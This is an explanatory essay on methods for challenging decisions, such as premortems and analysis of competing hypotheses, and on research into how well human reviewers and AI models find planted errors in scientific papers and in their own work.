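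Disagreement can help even when everyone involved is wrong. Suppose three interviewers compare two job candidates. They all know about the first candidate's two strengths. The second has three strengths, but each interviewer knows of a different one. Each therefore counts two strengths against one and prefers the first candidate, although together they know enough to choose the second. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. An ordinary discussion tends to confirm the mistake, since the interviewers already agree and have no reason to look further.

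In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three work on a similar problem with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even when no member had started with the right answer. The dissenters in those groups were also wrong, but the argument brought out facts that members would otherwise not have shared.

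Assigned dissent can also bring out such facts. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups using devil's advocacy made better choices than groups that discussed the problem freely. This is stronger evidence than the ratings of business plans, because a hidden profile has a best answer. It also suggests that an advocate who persuades nobody may still help by prompting colleagues to mention what they know. However, similar experiments led Waddell and colleagues to expect a smaller benefit when the relevant facts are harder to piece together.

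The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues worry that a team may choose the best solution and then implement it badly because its members no longer get along. They recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising each other constructively. De Dreu and Weingart's review of research on team conflict supports their caution, since it found that disagreement before a discussion tends to improve the decision, but the benefit quickly disappears as the conflict intensifies.

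### Considering the opposite

A person can run a simple challenge pass alone by asking what they would think if the evidence pointed the other way. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argue that several biases come from failing to think about possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They tested considering the opposite as a remedy in two experiments, one on how people evaluate evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality.

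The first experiment concerned capital punishment. People with strong views on it tend to find fault with a study that contradicts them and accept an equally good one that agrees with them. Lord and colleagues told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Asking this question reduced the bias more than the instruction to be fair. Most people presumably believe they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

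The technique also works on some errors that experts make. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just heard. They approached experts in a real-world setting, gave them a figure and asked for their own valuation. The figure had less influence on experts who first listed arguments against it. It still had some influence, since the researchers found in a second study that anchoring and considering the opposite had separate effects that added together.

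Asking for more arguments can backfire. In Sanna and Schwarz (2004), *Integrating Temporal Biases*, students listed either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing, some before a real exam and some just after learning their grades. The effect depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Most students can think of three ways to fail an exam, but they may struggle to find a ninth or tenth and take that difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. A manager who insists on a dozen objections to a plan could therefore make people more confident in it.

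A person who considers the opposite is also limited to what she knows and can imagine. The technique may help her weigh a fact she has been playing down, but it won't reveal that the ferry doesn't run on Sundays if she doesn't think to check the timetable.

### The premortem and the 30% claim

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Collins's *The premortem* describes Klein's procedure. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite or to avoid trouble. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete.

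In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem made people willing to share what they already knew, a benefit that might not show up in a count of newly discovered risks.

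The most repeated claim about premortems, that they improve foresight by 30%, comes from a study that counted people's reasons without assessing their quality. As Collins points out, *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found only that people came up with about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. Klein cited the paper when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

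The 30% increase in the 1989 result is compatible with teams finding more real threats or only adding far-fetched ones. Suppose a team would ordinarily list ten possible causes of failure, four of which are real threats. A 30% increase gives it thirteen. If the three extra causes are all real threats, the team has found seven instead of four. If all three are far-fetched, it has still found only four, and the share of its list that is real has fallen from 40% to 31%.

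The claim has since become even less faithful to the experiment. According to the Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, people who imagine that an event has already occurred have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes". This misstates an increase in the number of explanations as a success rate for predictions, which nobody had measured.

### What premortem experiments measured

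Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that they compared the premortem with several other ways of criticising a plan, such as listing pros and cons or only cons. The premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. After the students thought of solutions, their confidence recovered, and it rose most in the premortem group. The researchers credited the method's assumption that failure is certain and its focus on the reasons for failure.

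The students could not find out whether the lockdown plan was any good, so the experiment measured a change in confidence, not accuracy. Their confidence may have recovered because they had fixed real weaknesses in the plan, or only because solving problems they had thought up themselves made them feel better.

In 2017, researchers ran a more practical test of premortems with Army cadets at Michigan Technological University. Fifty-two cadets worked in small teams on six field exercises with tight time limits. Each team used a short premortem for half of the exercises and the usual military plan-checking procedure for the other half. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. Unlike most studies in this literature, this one measured what the cadets did as well as how they felt about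 their plans.

The premortem's advantage was less clear when the alternative also asked people to imagine trouble. In a second Michigan Tech experiment, 72 people individually criticised their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but drew attention to different sorts of problem. In a third experiment, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem did produce more reasons. Groups also thought of more solutions than individuals. Much of the premortem's benefit may come from seriously imagining failure, and only a small part from pretending that it has already happened.

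An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes, comes closest to a detection test. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan for adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or brainstorming. A panel of senior faculty scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams identified more risks that scored well on both, and recommended better changes.

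Gallop and Bischoff had based the plan on a real project, so they also knew which unexpected problems had caused trouble. The premortem teams found more of those problems. This matters more than the panel's scores because experienced people had missed these problems until they occurred. But the torpedo project is a single case, and another project could have failed for a reason that brainstorming would have found more easily.

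EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, also recommends premortems for identifying risks, after reviewing 39 held on real projects over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. But without comparable projects that went through another kind of review, it's unclear how many of the same risks teams would have found anyway.

### Lower confidence and better accuracy

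A fall in confidence after a premortem is an improvement only if people were overconfident, though some premortem advocates treat it as an improvement in itself. Suppose a firm's managers give each of ten projects a 90% chance of finishing on time, and only six do. A premortem that lowers every estimate to 70% makes the forecasts more accurate. If nine of the ten finish on time, the same fall makes them less accurate. In both cases the managers have learned nothing about which projects will be late, because every estimate fell by the same amount. A good challenge would lower confidence in the bad plans more than in the good ones.

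Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, tested how people react to an imagined failure in four studies with 2,345 participants. The participants predicted basketball play-off results or fantasy football scores, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that they had done badly and listed reasons why. Others listed reasons for a success or for an unspecified result. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and made them no more likely to take steps to avoid it, such as doing research or changing a prediction.

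This version of the premortem has no team, leader or shared plan, so Klein could fairly object that it isn't his. But it shows one way the exercise can also go wrong in a meeting. A recession, a strike and a hostile regulator are plausible causes of failure, but a list of only those gives the project manager little to change. She could ask the team to add something they could have done about each cause.

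People are not always overconfident. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites a study in which intelligence analysts were underconfident in their strategic forecasts. Researchers could remove much of that error afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme. A premortem that made those analysts more cautious would have increased the error.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

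The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to stop analysts from settling too early on a favourite explanation. The analyst makes a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. She works along each row, rating how well that item fits each explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. She can remove items that fit every explanation equally well, since they don't help her choose. She then adds up only the negative ratings in each column, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

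Ignoring the positive ratings can favour the explanation with less support. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, four of five pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, so A scores −2. Only one piece supports explanation B, weakly, and another weakly contradicts it, so B scores −1 and wins. The rule resembles Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. That idea suits a claim like "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, but hardly any single fact could refute the claim that a particular country is building a nuclear weapon. Intelligence evidence usually makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely, so an analyst who ignores the supporting evidence loses useful information.

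Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) became popular before anyone had tested it properly. A 2004 US law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. An official 2009 US handbook called ACH highly effective for handling large amounts of data but, as Mandel and colleagues note, cited no evidence.

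Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had on average 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to take their scheduled ACH training before the experiment and use the method during it. The others trained afterwards and worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, given how common each tribe was in the region and how often its members had each of twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from this information, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe. The most likely tribe had a probability of 46%, although it was not the most common one.

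| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities (random guesses: 0.33) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful the analyst thought each clue was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

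Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, and it was very large. The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which clues mattered, but their conclusions were no more accurate as a result. Among the other analysts, those who recognised the useful clues also tended to give better probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship among the ACH users. The most likely explanation is that people examine the evidence carefully when they fill in the ACH table, but then combine it using a bad rule that comes with the method.

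Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, examined the written work from the same experiment and found that the newly trained analysts had not followed all the steps of the method. Evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or favour evidence that supports a preferred explanation, was mixed. The ACH users were also less likely to take account of how common each tribe was, and their final conclusions matched their earlier judgements less often. ACH may have failed because the analysts didn't apply it properly, but they had just finished the training, and an agency can hardly expect them to follow the steps more closely a year later.

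Another objection is that real analysts seldom receive exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists, based on evidence that included words such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. Participants first said what probability they gave each of these terms, so the researchers could check whether their conclusions followed from their own reading of the evidence. ACH users were no more consistent than people with no special method. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The ACH users also treated evidence as favouring one explanation when it didn't distinguish between the two.

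Karvetski and Mandel describe several other tests, none much more encouraging. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced confirmation bias in people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts. Their study had only 24 participants in four conditions, too few to prove much either way. Most of the negative results come from a small group of frequent collaborators, so tests by others would be valuable, especially on cases that take analysts weeks and involve far more evidence.

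Mandel and colleagues got better results by applying simple arithmetic to the analysts' finished estimates. Each analyst's four probabilities often added up to far more than 100%, although the man could belong to only one tribe. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures by the smallest amount that made them add up correctly, the average error fell by 35%, and the difference between the ACH users and the others almost disappeared. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from random errors cancelling out, since averaging random guesses reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, which it could not do for random guesses. Adding a second analyst's figures improved the results significantly, as did adding a third, but no further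 addition did.

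## Which errors do human and AI reviewers catch?

When researchers plant serious errors in scientific papers, human reviewers find about 30% of them. AI models have found, on average, from 12% to 60%, depending on the model, its instructions and the kind of error. People and models both seem to do best when a single passage reveals the mistake. They do much worse when they have to compare distant parts of a paper or notice that something is missing.

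Research papers make a good test case because researchers have planted errors in them and tested whether people and AI models find them. Papers also contain most of what a challenger has to check elsewhere, such as sums, charts, reasoning and claims about the world. But the tests used different papers and errors, and some errors are far harder to find than others, so a model that finds 40% of the errors in one test isn't necessarily better than a person who finds 30% in another.

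### What journal reviewers find

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, tested 607 people who reviewed papers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Everyone received the same three papers over the study, and the researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. According to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, they found only about one of the five minor errors. Reviewers differed widely. The standard deviation for major errors in the first paper was 1.9, so it was fairly common to find only one or as many as four.

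The reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other major error. A medical trial should assign patients to treatments by chance, because if a doctor can steer the healthier patients towards a new drug, the drug will look better than it is. This is a well-known fault, and a reviewer can recognise it from the description of the method alone. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors, particularly errors in a study's context, which presumably include whether earlier research justified the study.

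Houghton points out that some reviewers recommended rejection before they had identified every error. Someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to keep looking, so the averages may understate how many errors reviewers can find. But this can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors. Houghton also notes that the study used only British reviewers, and that some may have known little about this type of trial.

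Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. Three reviewers who each find 29% of the major errors would together find 64% if their misses were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because several of them will report the same errors, such as biased randomisation.

Reviewers also miss errors in a paper's reasoning. In a test with a fictitious paper, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the paper's results did not support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

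People can do badly even when looking for only one kind of error. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers, ranging from medical students to professors, missed on average 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. A discrepancy was a pair of statements or results that could not both be true. In one, a measurement went from 1,546 to 1,539, a fall of 7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. Nobody had planted these errors. They were in a published journal article, so they had probably survived at least one check.

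### Training and checklists

Training reviewers helps only a little. In the *BMJ* trial, some reviewers attended a workshop, others studied a training package on their own, and a control group had no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reported that the two trained groups then found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, compared with 2.13 in the control group. The benefit had disappeared six months later.

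Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, gives different figures, 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, for what appears to be the same experiment. The review may have used results from a later round of the test. By either set of figures, training helped people find at most about one more of the nine errors, and Cochrane has little confidence in most of the evidence.

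*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomised trials at medical journals. Neither training reviewers nor hiding authors' names from them improved their reports. Telling reviewers that their names would be revealed improved the reports slightly. Checklists did not improve the final papers. Adding a reviewer who specialised in statistics improved them by 0.58 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a medium-sized effect.

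This result fits the earlier argument for choosing checkers who work differently, since statisticians and doctors look for different things. However, it comes from two small trials at one Spanish journal, covering 105 papers in total. The trials rated how fully and clearly each paper described the research, not whether the research was sound, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the statisticians found more errors.

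In another trial at the same journal, Cobo arranged an extra review of some papers against published reporting guidelines. Of these papers, 43% improved, compared with 20% of those with only the usual reviews. The average gain in quality was less certain, because its confidence interval included zero.

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, found a much larger difference when they gave inexperienced reviewers a narrow task. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one paper with a tool called COBPeer. The tool breaks eight important parts of a trial report, such as the method of randomisation and the harms to patients, into specific points, and the reviewer answers whether the paper covers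 each one. The reviewer also checks whether the trial's main outcome matches the one its researchers registered. The instructions allowed half an hour for the assessment.

Pairs of experienced researchers assessed the same papers to provide the correct answers. The beginners judged 6.39 of the nine items correctly on average, while the journals' own reviewers, with all their reports for a paper combined, got 5.03 right. The difference was largest for the faults themselves:

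| Measure | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported parts noticed | 86% | 20% |
| Complete parts wrongly criticised | 39% | 23% |
| Switched outcomes noticed | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes wrongly criticised | 23% | 2% |

The journals' reviewers did no better than chance at spotting incomplete reporting. They raised a concern about 20% of the incomplete parts and 23% of the complete ones. The beginners raised more false alarms but also caught far more gaps. By the break-even rule, acting on all the beginners' objections would reduce the number of errors if more than about 31% of the parts were incomplete. For the journals' reviewers, more than 53% would have to be incomplete. False alarms are also a small burden here, since an author can usually answer one in a sentence or two.

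The comparison is a little unfair to the journals' reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these nine items and the researchers treated silence about an item as a judgement that it was fine. The study tested whether reviewers noticed missing information, so a beginner with COBPeer might still be poor at recognising a badly designed trial.

Even so, COBPeer's success suggests that other checklists have disappointed because reviewers could ignore them. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their research. COBPeer, by contrast, produces its report only after the reviewer has assessed every item.

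### What AI reviewers find

Few journal reviewers have time to check every formula and cross-reference in a paper. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave this job to OpenAI's GPT-5 in *To Err Is Human*. One copy of the model searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proof steps and tables that disagreed with the text. A second copy removed findings that it judged to be false. Across 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal, the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

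The researchers then examined all 316 findings from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. To measure the detection rate, they made three copies of each of five papers written by team members and planted six mistakes in every copy. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60% of the 90 planted mistakes. If both rates hold for the whole collection, a typical paper contains between six and seven real mistakes, and the checker finds about four of them.

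Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers thought 86 of the 263 might change a result or seriously confuse a reader, and the checker had marked 62 of those 86 as potentially serious. All of these mistakes had survived peer review, but that doesn't prove that human reviewers can't see them, because a reviewer who notices a wrong equation number may not bother to mention it.

The precision figure needs some caution because the team that built the checker also judged its findings, and chose the 60 papers from those in which it had reported a potentially serious mistake. Like the insurer's challenger, the checker would also be right less often on papers with fewer errors.

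Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, set AI models a harder test. They took papers accepted at a 2025 AI conference and had either GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identify each paper's main claims, then rewrite one or more passages to introduce an error that undermined a claim. After discarding errors that looked too easy, the researchers showed each altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had written the error and told it that someone had undermined a claim. The copies found about half of the errors. The researchers discarded those too, which left 713 papers with errors that a capable model had already missed once.

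Five models then searched these papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, starting with the most important.

| Model | Error among its first three passages | Error among its ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The scoring was fairly generous, because a model only had to point to an affected passage, not explain the error. But people who checked a sample of 118 planted errors judged that 8 were not valid errors, so a few of the apparent misses may not be real misses.

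GPT-5 found 60% of the planted mistakes in one study and 39% in the other. Since the model was the same, much of the gap probably comes from how hard the errors were to find, though Bianchi and colleagues also used a different procedure. All five models in *FLAWS* date from 2025. AI companies have released considerably stronger ones since, so AI reviewers may now find more than these rates suggest.

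### Telling a model what to check

A model may miss an error because nobody asked it to look for one. Xi and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find deliberate flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked specifically to find errors. An ordinary review must also cover things such as originality and importance, which leaves less room for checking.

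In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) measured the effect of a more specific instruction. Alharbi used 145 errors planted in 55 papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference. Each error contradicted something else in the same paper, so a careful reader could in principle find it without outside knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Mistral's Pixtral Large wrote the reviews. An error counted as found only if the review identified where it was and what was wrong.

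When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. The rate rose to 22.2% when Alharbi added an instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and check that references to figures and tables matched their contents. When the models received only the text, Qwen's rate rose from 11% to 22% and Pixtral's from 18% to 25%.

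Both are open-weight models and neither is at the frontier, so their detection rates are a poor guide to what the best current models would find. The benefit of a specific instruction is more likely to carry over to those models, since GPT-4 and the beginners with COBPeer also did well with a narrower task. But Alharbi's instruction named several of the kinds of error that the papers contained, which probably made it more effective. A team reviewing new work has to guess which checks to ask for. Even with the instruction, the models missed 78% of the errors.

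Giving the models the figures as well as the text made them worse at finding errors, even though some of the planted errors concerned the figures. With the ordinary request, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. They also gave the papers higher marks. When the models had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never received.

The two models were also far too lenient. Working from the text, they gave every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, an average mark between 7.0 and 7.2 out of ten. Human reviewers gave the same groups averages from 3.4 to 6.8. When Qwen acted as editor, its decisions on which papers to accept matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average mark of at least six.

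Other models have shown the same leniency. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, cite a comparison on 22 papers submitted to a surgical journal. Human reviewers rejected 68.2% of the papers, while four AI models rejected between 0% and 9.1%. Leniency was also associated with missed errors at the *BMJ*, though it's unclear which causes which. Reviewers may not look very hard for errors when they expect a paper to be sound, or they may think well of a paper because they have found nothing wrong.

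### How the kinds of error compare

Researchers have measured some kinds of error much better than others. The table gives the available rates. Alharbi's figures come from the ordinary review request.

| Kind of error | Human reviewers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Biased randomisation | Over 60% of reviewers who rejected the paper, under 40% of the rest (Schroter and colleagues) | No rate |
| Invalid statistical claim | No rate | Pixtral 67–71%, Qwen 17–28% (Alharbi) |
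| Numbers that contradict each other | About 5%, including other discrepancies (NHS) | Pixtral 20–36%, Qwen 1–3% (Alharbi) |
| Trend described backwards | No rate | None found by either model (Alharbi) |
| Mathematics and formulas | No rate | 66.7% (Bianchi and colleagues) |
| Wrong or illogical explanation in the text | No rate | 55.9% (Bianchi and colleagues) |
| Conclusion that the results don't support | 32% of reviewers noticed (*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*) | No separate rate |
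| Table or figure | No separate rate | 61.9% (Bianchi and colleagues) |
| Wrong cross-reference | No rate | 53.8% (Bianchi and colleagues) |
| Missing controls | No rate | No rate |
| False premise | No rate | No rate |

Pixtral found most of the invalid statistical claims, probably because each is visible in a single sentence. In Alharbi's example, a paper claims that one method significantly outperforms another and gives a p-value of 0.08. Significance conventionally requires a p-value below 0.05, so the sentence contradicts itself. A contradictory number is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to connect a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract with one of 2.25 times in a table many pages later. A trend described backwards is harder still, because the reviewer first has to work out the real trend from the table.

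This explanation fits Pixtral better than Qwen, which missed most of the statistical errors too. Pixtral may also have had an unfair advantage, since Alharbi used it both to propose the errors and to judge whether the reviews had found them. An author checked 63 of those judgements and agreed with 92% of them, so the judging was probably sound. But Pixtral may still have proposed errors of a kind it could easily detect.

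Human and AI reviewers are difficult to compare on arithmetic because the 66.7% for GPT-5 also covers proofs and formulas. Tsybulnik and colleagues describe a case in which an AI model took seconds to find a tenfold calculation error that human reviewers had missed in published research on flame retardants. The case inspired the Black Spatula Project, which uses AI models to look for overlooked errors in scientific papers. This case is good evidence that a model can catch a serious arithmetical error that people missed, but we can't estimate from one success how often a model would miss such an error.

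The nearest AI result for conclusions that go beyond the evidence is from *FLAWS*, in which the models found between 20% and 39% of the planted errors, all of which undermined one of the paper's main claims. In the human test, the results were as reported and the error was in the conclusion. To catch that kind of error, a reviewer needs to judge how strong a claim the results can support, which is partly a matter of opinion. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore matters of opinion and report only mistakes with a clear right answer.

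The 61.9% for tables and figures is a poor measure of how well a model reads images, because the category includes captions and sums in tables. Alharbi tested this more directly with nine errors that only the image contradicted, such as a sentence calling a distribution lopsided when the figure showed it was symmetrical. The two models did not reliably check any of the planted figure errors against the images. Stronger models may well read charts better, but a team that depends on figures should test this separately.

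We lack good evidence on how well human or AI reviewers catch missing controls. Suppose a company gives a cold remedy to 200 people and reports that 90% recovered within ten days. Without a similar group who took nothing, nobody can tell whether the remedy helped. This fault is hard to plant in a test paper, because removing a control group means rewriting most of the paper, while a number can be changed with a find-and-replace edit, as Alharbi did. Bianchi and colleagues' checker would not have reported a missing control, because its instructions excluded choices of experimental design.

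The COBPeer study is the closest human evidence because it also concerned omissions. Reviewers noticed few missing details on their own, but noticed most of them when a question prompted them to look. A reviewer can see a wrong number on the page, but she can notice a missing control group only if she has some idea that there should be one. A list of questions can give her that idea if it includes the right ones.

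A false premise is also hard to catch, because everything else in the paper may agree with it. Alharbi's test excluded such errors by requiring each planted error to contradict evidence that remained in the paper. But Bianchi and colleagues give an example that their checker caught, in which a paper described a dataset as containing 30 million pairs when it contained about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training. It could not have caught a false figure about a dataset absent from its training unless the paper contradicted itself.

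People also seem to examine premises less well than procedures. A preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress looked at how 45 reviewers dealt with 12 *BMJ* articles. It rated the review process as effective at finding and managing errors in the studies themselves, with a median score of 4.5. The median was 2 for "mental model" errors, which appear to be faults in the assumptions behind a study. The scores cover the whole review process, including the editors' and authors' responses, so they can't be turned into detection rates.

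### Detection without precision, and precision without detection

The published rates for the *BMJ* reviewers, the models in *FLAWS* and the models in Alharbi's test measure only how many planted errors were caught, so mistaken criticisms don't lower a reviewer's score. In *FLAWS*, each model could list ten passages but each paper contained only one planted error, so most passages in a full list had to be unrelated to it. Some of those passages may have contained real mistakes that nobody had planted, and others must have been sound, but nobody knows how many there were of each.

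This makes it hard to decide whether Alharbi's checking instruction is worth using. The papers averaged 2.6 planted errors each, so an increase of ten percentage points means finding about one more error for every four papers. If the instruction also produced one extra false alarm per paper, someone would have to examine and reject about four mistaken objections for each additional error found. That extra work might be worthwhile for a drug trial but not for a student essay.

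For the 2,500 published AI papers, by contrast, people have checked a sample of the checker's findings, so there is a reasonable estimate of how many were right. The share of real mistakes that the checker found is much less certain, because the 60% detection rate comes from 90 mistakes planted in five papers. Mistakes that have survived peer review may be harder to find. If the checker finds only 40% of those, a typical paper contains nearly ten mistakes instead of six or seven.

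The COBPeer study measured both detection and false alarms because experienced people had judged every item in every paper, including the items that were fine. Judging every item takes much more work than planting errors, and the results depend on those judgments being right.

Without such an answer key, even large differences between reviewers are hard to interpret. Tsybulnik and colleagues had three AI models assess 20 published medical trials against all 37 points of CONSORT, the reporting guideline COBPeer is based on. ChatGPT-4o gave the papers 80.8% of the possible marks, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. So Claude withheld about 17 marks per paper and ChatGPT-4o about 7. Claude may have caught many gaps that ChatGPT-4o missed, or it may have marked down adequate reporting.

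Some of the disagreement may come from how the models applied the scoring rules. The models differed most on whether a paper explained why the trial had ended or stopped. If a trial ran to its planned end, one model could reasonably decide that this point didn't apply, which earned no marks, while another could treat it as satisfied and give full marks, even if both had read the trial in the same way.

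## Can an AI model find its own mistakes?

AI models can correct some of their own mistakes, but ordinary chat models often fail to correct errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly don't have this weakness. Asking a model whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer, because some models then abandon far more correct answers than wrong ones.

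### The expectation that checking is easier

Many people expect AI models to find checking easier than solving, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even a hard one that took an hour to solve. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) relied on a narrower assumption, that judging a criticism is easier than judging the work it criticises. For example, a reader can confirm a bug that someone points out more easily than she could have found it herself, but someone still has to find it first.

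The OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise some aspect of a passage and to criticise the summaries. Larger models were better at criticising their own work on most tasks, even though the flaws in that work were harder to spot. They could also use the criticisms to improve their summaries, while small models gained nothing from rewriting. However, the models seemed better at telling that an answer was flawed than at explaining what was wrong with it, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew. A critic that gives a low mark but can't name a flaw is like the insurer's challenger with a correct hunch but no evidence.

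Huang and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They found that models asked to revise their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve their accuracy and sometimes reduced it, according to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues also cite Tyen and colleagues (2024), whose models could repair an error when told where it was but could not find it themselves.

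These results come from an older generation of models. AI companies have since developed reasoning models, which write out their working at length and often recheck it before they answer. Whether this should help depends on why the older models failed. Rechecking does little for a model that lacks the knowledge to recognise an error, but a change in training or instructions might be enough for one that has the knowledge and doesn't use it.

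### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. In one condition, the model is asked "What is 1 + 1?" and Tsui writes the wrong answer, 3, into the model's own reply, as if the model had produced it, then lets the model continue. In the other, the same wrong answer appears in the user's message and the model replies to it. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the knowledge to recognise the error. In Tsui's example, the model explained to the user why the answer was 2, but ended its own reply after the 3 without correcting it.

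Tsui used three sets of errors: 286 in trivial questions like this one, 1,313 planted in the working of school mathematics problems, and 448 that language models had really made in mathematical solutions. A model counted as correcting an error if it reached the right final answer. The blind spot is the proportion of its correcting ability that a model loses when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

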